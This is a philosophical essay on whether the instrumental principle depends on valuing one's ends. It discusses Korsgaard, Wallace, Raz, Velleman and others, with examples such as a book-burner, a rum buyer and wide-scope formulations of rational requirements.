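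The first formula is also some distance away. In her later work, Korsgaard argues that nobody can act without a principle of choice. But she allows in *Self-Constitution* that a man who does whatever he is inclined to do, simply because he is inclined to do it, has adopted a universal principle, that of treating his inclinations as reasons. There is nothing moral about this principle, and *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* objects specifically to her attempt to derive the authority of the categorical imperative from the need for a principle of choice. Kong borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who sets out to kill someone. The Mafioso seems to have committed himself to an end and to the means, and he may have a strict code that he can cite in his defense. If that counts as giving himself a law, then giving oneself a law is compatible with murder.

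The argument could also stop in at least one place before morality. Kant recognized imperatives of prudence, under which people should pursue their own happiness. Korsgaard points out in her lecture that a real principle of this kind would fall between Kant's two categories. It would command a particular end no matter what else a person wanted, so it wouldn't be hypothetical, but it would give way to moral duties, so it wouldn't be fully categorical either. It would satisfy step 5 on its own, and someone could accept it while being indifferent to everyone else.

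Korsgaard doubts that Kant can have a principle of prudence. Kant says that people have the end of happiness by natural necessity. If he means only that they can't help *desiring* it, then no hypothetical imperative follows, since those depend on willing. If he means that they can't help *willing* it, the claim conflicts with his view that people choose their ends freely. And if people always pursued happiness, they wouldn't need an imperative to pursue it. Still, Kant describes a man with gout who decides to enjoy a treat now and put up with the consequences, which suggests that he thought people could defy prudence. These difficulties concern Kant's grounds for the principle and don't show that only morality could provide required ends.

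### The person who is always derailed

In her second argument, Korsgaard considers someone who never follows the instrumental principle. Suppose Joan drops every project as soon as something gets in its way. She means to see the dentist but is too timid, and she means to write a letter but is too idle. When she isn't timid or idle, she is depressed. Korsgaard says that if I "always allow myself to be derailed" like this, then I never really will an end. My desire for the end and the desires that draw me away from it each move me in turn, and there is no difference between my will and the impulses in me. Korsgaard concludes that I do not exist as an agent.

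The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver object that this argument gives a person reason to follow the principle only when she breaks it often enough to put her agency at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection. If Joan has been resolute all her life and stays at home just this once, her will survives, yet the argument was supposed to show that she is at fault on this occasion.

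Korsgaard might answer that if people determine what they do only to the extent that they follow the principle, then each lapse is itself a small failure to be in charge of what one does, whether or not it leads to a bad habit with further consequences. Similarly, one ungrammatical sentence is defective as English even if the speaker's English isn't at risk of getting worse. This reply applies to Joan's single lapse, and it seems closer to what Korsgaard needs. But it shows only that Joan's willing was defective today, not that she has a reason to avoid the defect, since she may not care about being an agent on every occasion, or at all.

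The argument also doesn't show that Joan must value her ends. Timidity and idleness threaten her will because they can stop her from pursuing those ends. Suppose she thinks poorly of everything she sets out to do but does it anyway, despite timidity and idleness. Her will then differs clearly from her passing impulses, perhaps more clearly than in most of us. If agency requires only this kind of steadiness, that requirement supports the instrumental principle without supporting either the endorsement reading or the required-ends reading.

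### Kantians who disagree

Many of Kant's readers think he didn't need valued ends or the moral law to explain hypothetical imperatives, but they disagree about what he used instead.

Thomas Hill argued in 1973 that one general principle, The Hypothetical Imperative, lies behind all the particular hypothetical imperatives. Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, describes the resulting standard view, on which the principle binds everyone and requires each person either to take the means or not to have the end. Schroeder argues that Kant instead thought a hypothetical imperative binds only people who have the end in question. *Were Kant's hypothetical imperatives wide-scope oughts?* (2014) answers Schroeder's three main textual arguments and finds the standard view compatible with what Kant says.

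According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each reading has a problem. Kant remarks that a doctor who wants to cure his patient and a poisoner who wants to kill his victim both need to know what will work. If having an end is enough to make the means required, reason requires the poisoner to administer the poison, while the moral law forbids it. Some interpreters avoid this conflict by saying that, for Kant, nobody can will an immoral end in the relevant sense. But then the principle doesn't apply to a bungling poisoner, who seems as incoherent as a bungling doctor. The standard view accommodates him easily, because he can comply by giving up the murder. But a requirement that binds everyone, whatever their ends, no longer looks very hypothetical.

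Hypothetical imperatives could in a sense depend on a categorical one even though Korsgaard's step 5 is false. If Hill is right, they rest on the instrumental principle, which is unconditional but doesn't require anyone to adopt an end. Even if the principle is unconditional, that doesn't settle where it gets its authority. Philippa Foot pointed out that a rule of etiquette can apply to people whatever their ends are, and that they may still have no reason to follow it.

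*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* rejects both Hill's principle and Korsgaard's argument, and claims that people generate instrumental norms by willing. Its example is someone determined to lose twenty pounds who concludes that the only way is to give up chocolate. He couldn't consistently be determined to lose the weight without believing that some means is available to him. Once he has identified the means, from his own point of view he has to give up chocolate. But he still feels a strong urge to eat it, and because of this resistance he experiences the necessity as a demand, an "ought", which disappears if he drops the goal.

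The paper grants Korsgaard that, in deciding to lose weight, this person holds that pursuing the goal is better than not pursuing it. But his standard might be pleasure, self-interest or morality, and he may know that by some other standard he ought not to do it. The paper calls this a "subjective" reason. Korsgaard's claim that you have a reason to take the means if you have a reason to pursue the end therefore requires only a subjective reason for the end, and the end need not meet any objective standard. This comes close to accepting the endorsement reading, at least in a thin form, while rejecting the required-ends reading.

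The paper's argument is a good reply to step 5 and to the idea that instrumental norms would vanish if there were no moral ones, but it is less successful at showing that instrumental norms need no support at all. The dieter can't *consistently* pursue his goal and refuse the means, and the paper treats consistency as enough. But Korsgaard objected that the syllogism assumed the rational requirement it was supposed to explain, and she could raise the same objection to a requirement of consistency.

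Kong objects that Korsgaard has changed what Kant was analysing. In the *Groundwork*, the concept of willing an end contains the concept of willing the means. Korsgaard looks for the latter in the concept of a rational agent instead, which lets her bring in self-legislation and, eventually, morality. But Kant says that principles which presuppose a desired object are all empirical and "furnish no practical laws". He also says that we can always escape such a precept by abandoning the purpose, and he doesn't think we can escape laws this way. Kong adds that if all willing is already moral in form, the moral law loses the role Kant intended for it, as a higher standard for criticizing how people pursue their ends. It can have that role only if instrumental reasoning has standards of its own.

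This seems a convincing reading of the *Groundwork*, and Korsgaard places the view she prefers in Kant's later thought. Kong's account of the standards is less convincing. Kong derives them from good theoretical thinking, such as a sound grasp of causes and effects, together with practical efficiency. On this view, someone who fails to respond appropriately to her situation either isn't sufficiently aware of it or lacks the relevant experience. That describes a person who takes the wrong road because she has misread the map. But Joan has read the map correctly, so no standard for forming beliefs about causes will explain what is wrong with her staying at home.

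## Whether anyone can choose an end without thinking it good

The fourth step of Korsgaard's argument is that anyone who wills an end must think there is a reason to pursue it. A single person who committed herself to an end while seeing no reason to pursue it would be a counterexample. Wallace offers two possible counterexamples, a man looking for rum and a person burning books, but only the second threatens the step.

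### The rum and the books

A man thinks he really shouldn't drink tonight, but he decides to buy a bottle of rum. The first shop he drives to is closed and the second has none left. He keeps looking, though he still thinks he shouldn't.

This is akrasia. If choosing something were the same as judging it best, he would have stayed at home. But he presumably expects to enjoy the rum and may count that as some reason to buy it, so the case by itself is compatible with step 4.

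The case is a problem for Korsgaard's idea that people who choose give themselves a law. She has explained akrasia by saying that a person can "make an exception of the moment or the case". Wallace argues that if the man thinks it is permissible to give in tonight, he isn't acting against his judgement after all. If he is deliberately violating a principle he still accepts, it is hard to see what law his choice contains. Korsgaard could say that he *judges* it best to stay at home but *commits* himself to the rum. Wallace replies that this concedes the point, because commitment is then something beyond accepting a judgement about what to do.

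In the other case, someone in a spiteful mood resolves to burn all her roommate's books. She carts them to the fire and burns them without believing that this is good or justified in any way. Her choice leaves room for failure, as Korsgaard requires, because she might overlook the cookbooks in the kitchen. She isn't a heroic existentialist either, since she doesn't think that resolving to do something so silly makes it worth doing.

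A defender of step 4 will say that she must see some reason to burn the books, probably that it will hurt her roommate. Wallace allows that some book-burners would think this way. But a person can be drawn to hurting someone and still deny, with some shame, that the other person's pain counts in favour of anything. Insisting that she secretly thinks otherwise is much like insisting that a person who doesn't take the means to an end never had that end.

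Wallace admits that the book burner, if she saw nothing to be said for burning the books, would almost certainly stop when a football game on television caught her interest. Wallace credits the example to the philosopher Ruth Chang. It seems to support Korsgaard, who thinks that people need something to say for their ends if they are to resist distraction. Wallace explains it differently. Intense spite leaves little room for an interest in football, so by the time the game interests her, the spite has faded and she is no longer tempted to burn the books. Wallace also thinks people have a kind of "volitional inertia". They flip through the channels long after they have seen that there is nothing on, and sometimes they turn on the television already knowing it.

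This explanation seems plausible. She stays at the fire out of spite, which according to Wallace works partly by making the burning look attractive to her. The case therefore counts against the endorsement reading but not against the appearance reading.

### Cleverness

Even if people can have ends they don't endorse, the instrumental principle might apply only to the ends they do endorse. Wallace argues against this, starting from what he calls cleverness, which is skill in pursuing ends that one believes to be bad. (The word comes from English translations of Aristotle, though Wallace uses it loosely.) A man who believes that drinking is bad shows cleverness if he tracks down the only shop in town that sells rum at midnight.

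Suppose he has found out which shop has the rum and knows that he will get it only if he decides to drive there now. He is still determined to have it, but he sits in his parked car and doesn't decide to go. When he was driving from shop to shop, his fault, in his own view, was having the wrong end. Now he is also failing to pursue it. Wallace regards this as a lapse in instrumental rationality, and infers that the principle applies to people whether or not they endorse their ends.

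The lapse of the man in the car is better evidence of a norm than people's skill in pursuing bad ends, because he seems to have gone wrong in the same way as Joan. Skill doesn't show that someone is following a norm, since a burglar can be very good at picking locks although reason doesn't require him to pick any.

Someone might reply that he is better off in the car, since he shouldn't be buying rum at all. That is true, and Wallace doesn't say that he has a reason to drive to the shop, or even that he should think he has one. Like Joan, he could become coherent by giving up his end. (Wallace explains the incoherence by the beliefs that an intention brings with it.)

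Korsgaard's better reply is that the man does endorse his end a little, because he thinks he will enjoy the rum. Wallace's argument can answer this only with the other case. Suppose the book-burner remembers the cookbooks and knows that they will burn only if she decides to fetch them. She is still set on burning every book in the house, but she stands by the fire and doesn't decide to go in. She seems just as incoherent as the man in the car, and it is hard to believe that seeing no reason at all to burn the cookbooks would make her *more* coherent.

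### Intention and belief

Korsgaard thinks that the practical counterpart of belief is willing, not desire, and that willing is normative just as believing is. Wallace accepts the first claim and rejects the second. As G. E. Moore pointed out, it is paradoxical to say "it is raining, but I don't believe it", because to believe something is to be committed to its truth. But it isn't paradoxical to say "I really ought to do this, but I'm going to do that instead". People say such things all the time, and they don't have to mean by "ought" only what other people think they ought to do.

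Beliefs can also go against reasons, so Wallace has to state the contrast carefully. Parents may go on believing that their daughter is alive while granting that all the evidence suggests she went down with her ship. They can do this because the evidence could be misleading, but they could not go on believing it while accepting that she *is* dead. The man looking for rum, by contrast, goes out even though he accepts that staying at home really would be better, and not just that the evidence points that way.

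T. M. Scanlon has suggested that belief can be akratic too. I may know that Jones is an artful deceiver, yet be so affected by his warmth when I am with him that I find myself thinking I can rely on him. Wallace answers that Jones's manner prompts this thought in me, but that I don't believe it as long as I know he is a deceiver.

The contrast shows that intending to do something doesn't involve judging it *best*. It doesn't as clearly refute the endorsement reading, because someone who says "I ought to work, but I'm going to watch the game" may well think the game is worth watching. A fairer test would be "There is nothing whatever to be said for burning these books, but I'm going to burn them". That sounds strange, but the person seems strange rather than the combination of words, and we would be more inclined to try to stop her than to ask what she meant. So the contrast with belief still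 gives Wallace some support.

### The guise of the good

Defenders of the guise of the good would say that Wallace has misdescribed the book-burner. They hold that people see some good in whatever they desire or pursue. Tenenbaum finds versions of this doctrine as early as Plato and reports that Kant called it an "old formula of the schools".

Its best-known modern support comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Tenenbaum illustrates how such questions end. If a man says that he is pumping water so that it will flow another mile south, you will want to know why he wants that. If he says that it will reach children who otherwise have no clean water, you can stop asking, because he has shown you something desirable about what he is doing.

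Sometimes people have no answer when asked what is good about their end. Anscombe describes someone who simply wants a saucer of mud, and a man who hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and, when asked why, says he just thought he would. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he has no interest in hearing anything. The guise of the good explains why these people baffle us, since we can't see what good they see in what they are doing.

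But the book-burner doesn't baffle us, because everyone knows what spite is. The man with the green books may baffle us because he has no motive we recognize, rather than because he sees no good in what he does. Kieran Setiya adds that seeing an action as good isn't enough to make it intelligible. If the man told us that it was good to have green books on the roof, we would understand him little better. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* replies that this objection works only because defenders of the doctrine have said too little about intelligibility. On the paper's account, intelligibility depends on how the action appears to the agent. If that is right, the examples support a claim about how actions appear to people, but not yet a claim about what people judge.

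Raz (2008) argues in *On the Guise of the Good* that people who act intentionally do so because they believe there is some good in what they are doing. They know what they are doing, and their beliefs about the action lead them to do it and guide them until they finish. Raz takes this to mean that they approve of the action, and holds that people approve of things for their value. He compares intention to fear, which is fear partly because the frightened person thinks she is in danger.

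Raz's "good" is very broad. A miner who votes to keep a colliery open says he has no hope of saving it and explains his vote as "Just principles". He might deny that his vote does any good, but he thinks his principles require it, and for Raz that is enough. Raz also doesn't expect people to think about value while they act, or to agree when a philosopher tells them that they believe in it. Johnny slaps the bathwater with his palm because he is being a fish and "that's what fish do". Raz says Johnny believes there is some good in play-acting, and admits that the main ground for saying so may be the doctrine itself. He compares this to concluding that Johnny believes his brother is unmarried because Johnny believes his brother is a bachelor.

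As Raz recognizes, nobody can rely on the doctrine in this way before establishing it. The argument from guidance doesn't seem to establish it for the book-burner. Her beliefs about where the books are and what will burn guide her from the shelves to the fire, but the dispute is about whether she also approves of what she is doing.

### Raz's exceptions

Raz accepts that the doctrine has exceptions. Rachel, a kleptomaniac, walks out of a supermarket with a tin of pickled gherkins and sees no reason to have taken it. People stroke their hair absentmindedly or kick the nearest object in anger. Raz says such actions are intentional only to a reduced degree, because the person has less control over them than usual or her attention is elsewhere. He therefore restricts the doctrine to actions people perform with an "independent" intention, the kind they can have before they start to act, such as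 an intention to fly to New York next week.

The book-burner fits badly among these exceptions. She has to build a fire, make several trips to the yard and remember the kitchen, and she could have planned all this in advance. Raz says the idle exceptions are mostly simple bodily routines, unlike giving a party or writing a novel, and burning a library seems closer to giving a party.

She has more in common with Jamie, the exception Raz finds hardest. An accident outside Jamie's window has left people horribly injured. He can't help them, he knows the sight will sicken him, and he could stay away, but he goes to the window and looks. He thinks he has no reason to look. Raz suggests that Jamie may be confused about the concept of a reason, because people may in fact have reason to satisfy urges like his. But philosophers disagree about whether urges give people reasons, and someone can be wrong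 about that without being confused about the concept. Even if Jamie is confused, he doesn't judge that there is a reason to look, and the endorsement reading says he must.

In *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, Fix (2026) accommodates exceptions more generally by interpreting the guise of the good as a claim about the nature of a capacity, and argues that this explains both how the supposed counterexamples are possible and why they are odd. This may well protect the doctrine, since a claim about what human action is like at its best or most typical can be true despite a few strange cases. But it doesn't protect step 4, because Korsgaard says that in order to will an end, a person *must* see a reason for it, and the instrumental principle seems to apply to odd choices as much as to ordinary ones.

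### Desiring the bad

Michael Stocker complained in "Desiring the Bad" (1979) that philosophers overwhelmingly believed that "the good and only the good attracts". He argued that people often desire things they regard as worthless or bad, and desire them under that description. In "The Guise of the Good" (1992), Velleman tries to explain how this can happen. He says the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square" who never does anything without thinking it desirable, and he wants a theory that allows for people who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk".

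Velleman argues from a comparison between belief and other attitudes. Whether I believe that I am rich, assume it for the sake of argument or fantasize about it, I treat "I am rich" as true. Only belief also aims to get the truth right, which is why a belief can justify another belief but a fantasy can't justify anything. Similarly, to desire something is to treat it as something to be brought about. A desire would amount to a judgement of value only if it also aimed to get right what *should* be brought about.

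Velleman thinks desire aims at the attainable rather than the good. I can wish for what I think is impossible, and hope for what already seems to be so, but I can't desire either. I can, however, desire what I think is bad. A shopping list may record what a household needs, but someone may also write one to make a lottery ticket more exciting, and that list doesn't justify buying anything. Velleman concludes that, from the agent's point of view, desires can no more justify an action than fantasies can.

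In *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe thought even this could make sense as the pursuit of a good: Satan might condemn goodness as slavish and value the liberty of a will that doesn't submit. Velleman objects that this turns him into a "rather sappy Satan", who loves liberty and glory and rejects other goods for their sake. Tenenbaum replies that Satan shows no interest in foul-tasting food, badly played music or boring activities. If badness as such attracted him, these should too. This is a good reply about Satan, but it doesn't cover someone who is attracted to one kind of badness and sees no good in it.

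Velleman's own example is a man in despair after a profound disappointment. He smashes some crockery because doing so is utterly worthless. He isn't trying to make himself feel better, which strikes him as one more ludicrous project. If smashing the crockery seemed like a good thing to do, even for someone in despair, he would avoid it.

As Velleman describes him, this man may satisfy the endorsement reading. Velleman says that the man acts for a reason, because smashing things makes sense in light of his despair, and that he still cares about doing what makes sense. Gregory (2013), in *The Guise of Reasons*, distinguishes the view that we desire only what we believe to be good from the view that we desire only what we believe we have reason to do, and notes that Velleman seems to reject the first but keep something like the second. The endorsement reading is about reasons, so it could accommodate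 a man who thinks he has reason to do something worthless. Wallace finds it strained to say that the man still cares about doing what makes sense, since someone who didn't care at all whether what he was doing was good would presumably not care whether it made sense either. If Wallace is right, the man is a counterexample to the endorsement reading after all.

Setiya goes further and argues that people who act for a reason need to know what explains their action but needn't regard the explanation as a justification. According to the review of his *Practical Knowledge* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he denies that they must see what they are doing as good even at first sight, so his view also conflicts with the appearance reading.

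Tenenbaum suspects that this argument confuses two points of view. I can explain *your* action by a reason that I know to be bad, but it doesn't follow that I can decide to act on a reason that I consider bad. Raz makes a related point about Jill, who killed Jim. Perhaps she was jealous, felt a rush of blood to the head and knew that she would inherit his money. Her jealousy and the rush of blood may explain why she felt an urge to kill him, but only the inheritance explains why she decided to do it instead of resisting. This seems right about Jill, but the book-burner can decide to burn the books *because it will hurt him*, and that explains her decision just as the inheritance explains Jill's. The two sides again disagree about whether she must also think that his pain counts in favour of burning them.

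### The retreat to appearances

Most of these cases are less of a problem for someone who holds only that ends must *look* good. Gary Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player may think there is nothing good about doing so, but on Tenenbaum's view it still looks good to him, just as an optical illusion persists after someone knows it is an illusion.

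But if the squash player hits his opponent, he has acted on the illusion, not just suffered it. Donald Davidson proposed that an akratic person makes two judgements. A student who watches television instead of studying judges that *given all the relevant considerations* it is best to study, but also judges, without qualification, that it is best to watch television. These judgements are compatible, although it is irrational to make both. Critics replied that some people also act against their unqualified judgement.

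Tenenbaum answers that the student doesn't have to judge television better than studying. In choosing to watch, she takes watching to be good, although she has already discounted the appearance that it is. She is like someone who forms a belief on discredited evidence. On this view, taking something to be good is part of intending it, as taking something to be true is part of believing it. It isn't a further belief about goodness, so she can take watching to be good while believing that she ought to study. This also avoids Velleman's objection that young children want things long before they have the concept of being worth wanting.

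Korsgaard could adopt this view and say that everyone who wills an end endorses it in Tenenbaum's sense. But this endorsement couldn't hold anyone to an end, as her third step requires. If taking the end to be good is just part of intending it, the book-burner can't use it to keep up her resolve, just as I can't support my belief that it is raining by pointing out that I take it to be true.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall suggested to Wallace a different way to use appearances. Perhaps people who act akratically choose "on the hypothesis" that their end is valuable, and the instrumental principle binds them relative to that hypothesis. Wallace replies that the man looking for rum rejects this hypothesis, so it is unclear why a requirement based on it should still bind him.

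That is too quick as it stands, because people can reason from hypotheses they reject. A mathematician who assumes that there is a largest prime number, in order to refute it, must still draw the right conclusions from the assumption. Darwall could say that the man in the car is similarly bound for as long as he acts on the hypothesis that the rum is worth having. But both can drop their assumptions whenever they like, and the man's stays in force only because he is still set on getting the rum. His intention then seems to explain why the principle applies to him, with no help from the hypothesis.

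Pendlebury's 2025 interpretation of Kant gives a reason to doubt that attractions must present their objects as good to matter in deliberation. On this interpretation, people's inclinations needn't come from reason. They count in deliberation because every finite rational being has happiness as an end, and happiness consists in satisfying one's inclinations in a systematic way. Pendlebury calls happiness a "big end with little ends in it". If this is right, Joan's fondness for her tooth can bear on her decision without presenting the tooth as good, because keeping the tooth could be one of the little ends.

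### What the cases leave standing

The cases of the book-burner and Jamie probably refute the endorsement reading, unless someone can show that both must see a reason they deny seeing. The rum case doesn't refute it, and the case of Velleman's man in despair may not either. The reading is still very plausible as a claim about what people usually do, and Wallace himself regards choices like the book-burner's as the exception.

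The appearance reading does better. Wallace accepts that choice always presupposes "at least the apparent value of the ends chosen", and even the book-burner and Jamie are attracted to what they do. But how much this concedes depends on what looking good means. Velleman points out that a person can "find" something attractive simply by being attracted to it, as he can find his dinner indigestible simply by having a cramp. If looking good means only that, the appearance reading is nearly trivial, but if it means more, the man who smashes crockery because it is worthless is at least an awkward case for it.

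Apparent value, in either sense, cannot explain why the instrumental principle applies to a person's ends. Someone torn between finishing a paper and seeing a film finds both attractive, but the principle applies only once she intends to finish the paper, and finishing it may look no better to her then than it did before.

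## Explaining the principle as consistency among intentions and beliefs

The book-burner seems to be at fault when she doesn't decide to fetch the cookbooks, even though she sees no reason to burn them. If her fault doesn't depend on what she thinks of her end, perhaps it lies in how her intentions and beliefs fit together. Philosophers usually test this idea with a worse end than hers.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he doesn't intend to kill his rival, he is incoherent in the same way as Joan, but nobody wants to tell him to commit the murder.

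### Narrow and wide scope

Whether the instrumental principle commits us to telling him that depends on how we write it:

- Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, you intend M.

The ruler meets both conditions in the narrow-scope form, so by modus ponens rationality requires him to intend the murder. If people ought to do whatever rationality requires, he ought to intend it, and he has brought this about just by being ambitious.

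In the wide-scope form, the requirement covers the whole conditional, which Brunero marks with brackets in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*. The ruler can comply by intending the murder, by ceasing to intend to stay in power, or by ceasing to believe that the murder is necessary. The requirement therefore doesn't imply that the ruler is rationally required to intend the murder. That conclusion would need a further principle, that whenever rationality requires a conditional and its first part is true, rationality requires the second part. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, call this principle questionable and report that many philosophers reject it. They also point out that the wide-scope requirement can be stated without an "if", as a ban on the combination of intending E, believing that one must intend M to achieve it, and not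 intending M.

Thomas Hill found a requirement of this kind in Kant. In 1983, Stephen Darwall used the idea to argue against the view that all reasons depend on a person's desires or ends. In Kiesewetter and Worsnip's adaptation of Darwall's example, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo is irrational. On Darwall's account, Jo's attitudes don't cohere, and that can be a fault even if Jo has no reason to use a cleaver. He therefore rejected the inference that Jo must be ignoring such a reason, which would have supported the conclusion that people's ends, however horrible, give them reasons.

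John Broome made the same point about belief. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but also believes that he himself can't fly. Ali has an extra problem that he wouldn't have if he thought he could fly, but his first two beliefs surely don't give him a good reason to think so. If beliefs always made whatever they entail reasonable, every belief would make itself reasonable, because every proposition entails itself.

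The wide-scope view removes one of the main attractions of the "worth" reading, which was that it stopped people from bootstrapping, or creating reasons just by adopting ends. The wide-scope view already rules this out, so the principle can be applied to an end without first checking whether the end is worth pursuing. Kiesewetter and Worsnip list Korsgaard among those who take the requirement to have narrow scope. The goodness of ends may matter so much to her partly because, if willing an end is enough to make the means required, she needs some way to exclude the ruler's end.

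### Whether all the ways out are equally good

The main objection to the wide-scope view is that it treats the three ways of complying alike, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains, they don't seem equally rational. Suppose the ruler, who has good evidence that his rival is about to depose him, stops believing that murder is necessary because he finds it distasteful. He has complied, but this seems a worse response than giving up power. Critics add that giving up the end looks more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

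Defenders such as Jonathan Way, Brunero and Broome reply that the ruler breaks a different rule when he drops his belief. Rationality also restricts what people may base their attitudes on, and it forbids basing a belief about a rival's plans on a distaste for murder. That is wishful thinking, which would be irrational even if it made all his other attitudes coherent. The coherence requirement doesn't have to explain this, just as a rule against contradicting oneself doesn't have to determine which of two contradictory statements to withdraw.

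This reply seems sufficient. The complaint about escaping is even weaker, because someone who leaves the car at home after drinking has complied with the ban on drunk driving rather than evaded it.

### Wallace's explanation

Forbidding a combination of attitudes doesn't explain what is wrong with it. The principle doesn't apply to mere wants, so the explanation must depend on how intending differs from wanting.

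The instrumental principle can apply before a person has begun to act. Tenenbaum proposes that the instrumental requirements apply to people who are intentionally pursuing an end. Brunero replies with the example of a swimmer who has decided to enter tomorrow's race and knows that he has to register online. Registration is about to close, and he doesn't intend to register. He already seems irrational, even though he hasn't packed his swimming things or looked up directions, and may never do so.

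Broome bases his explanation on what people intend and believe. Joan intends to make it true that she will keep her tooth, and she believes she must see the dentist to keep it. What she intends and what she believes can both be true only if she sees the dentist. So if she isn't set to make it true that she sees the dentist, she thwarts her own intention. Wallace objects that this explanation would require people to intend too much. He intends to drive to campus for an eleven o'clock class, and at that time of year he can't do so without crushing a lot of acorns. It would be odd to say that rationality requires him to intend to crush them. Broome can answer that people need to intend only the necessary means, not the necessary consequences, but he then has to explain what intending something adds to being set to make it true.

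Wallace's alternative is to look for the fault among the person's beliefs. In Joan's case it runs as follows:

1. Joan intends to keep her tooth, so she believes that it is possible for her to keep it.
2. She believes that this is possible only if she intends to see the dentist.
3. She doesn't intend to see the dentist and, being minimally self-aware, she believes that she doesn't.
4. If what she believes in lines 2 and 3 is true, it isn't possible for her to keep the tooth.
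5. So the beliefs in lines 1, 2 and 3 can't all be true.

If she decides to go, she will no longer have the belief in line 3, and if she gives up on the tooth, she can drop the belief in line 1. Line 1 also explains why merely wanting to keep the tooth would not put her at fault. Wallace points out that someone can want global warming to stop immediately while knowing that it can't, but he doesn't think anyone can *intend* something they believe is impossible.

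"Possible" here is narrower than physically possible. A helicopter could pick Wallace up at ten to eleven and drop him at his office, but he has no reason to expect one, so he plans as if it can't happen. He also rules out stealing his neighbour's car, either because he knows he would never do it or because he regards it as morally out of the question. So a person's values can affect which means she counts as possible. But none of the five lines mentions whether she thinks well of her end, and the argument works just as well for the ruler and the book-burner.

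The second line needs more support than it gets. In the usual definition of means-end incoherence, Joan believes that she *will* keep the tooth only if she intends to see the dentist. If she also knows that she doesn't intend to go, it follows that she won't keep the tooth as things stand, but not that she *can't*. She might reasonably think that keeping the tooth is still possible because she could still decide to go, and then her beliefs don't clash. Wallace could reply that possibility depends on what she takes as settled, but she hasn't settled whether to go.

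A stronger premise would avoid this problem. Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have defended versions of the view that whoever intends to do something believes that she *will* do it. Joan would then believe that she will keep the tooth, that she will keep it only if she intends to go, and that she doesn't intend to go, and these beliefs are inconsistent. But the premise is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Michael Bratman's example of a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doesn't believe that he will, because he knows that he tends to go on "autopilot" once he is riding. He still seems to intend to stop, and he would be at fault if he didn't intend to take the only road that passes the shop.

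Even Wallace's weaker premise has possible exceptions. Richard Holton uses a case of Anscombe's, in which a man is certain he will break down under torture but is determined not to. Holton thinks a person can intend something without regarding it as a live possibility, though doing so may be irrational.

### False beliefs about one's own intentions

A different objection, which Bratman anticipated in 1981 and Broome put to Wallace, concerns the third line. Suppose Joan has told so many people she is going to the dentist that she believes she intends to go, though she has never decided to. Her beliefs are consistent, since she believes that she can keep the tooth if she intends to go and that she does intend to. But she hasn't complied with the instrumental principle, because she lacks the intention. Conversely, if she does intend to go but carelessly believes that she doesn't, her beliefs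 are inconsistent although she has complied.

Wallace answers that people can normally know their own intentions easily. If Joan sincerely went on believing that she intended to see the dentist, the belief would start to shape her plans just as an intention does. She would keep the afternoon free and turn down other invitations. Distraction might make her wrong for a moment, but a little reflection would correct her, so it is irrational to go on being wrong. If she can rationally believe that she intends to go only when she does intend to, then the only rational way to keep her end and make her beliefs consistent with it is to form the intention.

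Wallace doubts that there are unconscious intentions, but he considers a man who unconsciously intends to avenge an imagined childhood slight. It wouldn't be irrational for the man to be wrong about his intention, so the argument wouldn't apply to him. Wallace thinks this is the right result, because it also doesn't seem irrational for the man to neglect the means to his revenge.

This answers the case of Joan's self-deception well, but it handles ordinary lapses less well. In another of Bratman's examples, you have changed your shopping day from Friday to Thursday but have momentarily forgotten the change. You intend to shop on Thursday but believe that you intend to shop on Friday. Your belief is false, but false beliefs aren't usually incoherent, and Wallace needs a special reason why false beliefs about intentions should be.

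Another difficulty is how the conflict should be resolved. When someone's beliefs clash, she should normally go by the evidence. Joan knows her own mind, so she has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to see the dentist. If she also has good evidence that the dentist is necessary, she should conclude that the tooth is lost and give up on it. But she can equally well decide to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for a related account, on which intending something merely excludes believing that one will fail, and it seems to arise for Wallace's as well. Joan can make her belief about her intentions false by forming the intention, but that isn't how people respond to evidence. If a man's beliefs imply that the kitchen is dirty, he can clean it, but no rule about belief requires him to.

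Wallace's account also does not explain a closely related fault. Someone who intends to go to tonight's game and also intends not to go is plainly incoherent, but she can believe without contradiction that it is possible for her to go and possible for her not to go. If her fault needs another explanation, Joan's may too.

Wallace claims to explain only part of what people call instrumental rationality, much of which concerns means that aren't strictly necessary. If you are giving a paper at a summer conference, you don't have to start work on it tomorrow, but it might be a good idea given everything else you hope to do. Wallace thinks that norms about such optional means probably do presuppose that people endorse their ends. This concedes a lot to Korsgaard, since most means are optional, but it doesn't affect the principle she was discussing, which is about necessary means.

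### Bratman's appeal to self-governance

Bratman (2016) connects the general puzzle to the value of ends by asking what the problem is with not intending the means "if you have no good reason for the end."

Part of the answer is that planning is useful, because people with limited time and attention do better if they settle some questions in advance and then look for means to carry out those decisions. But Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, accepts that this isn't enough. It may be useful for Joan to be someone who generally takes the means to her ends, but that doesn't show what is wrong with her staying at home today. Similarly, a habit of checking the stove before leaving the house is useful even though the check achieves nothing on most days.

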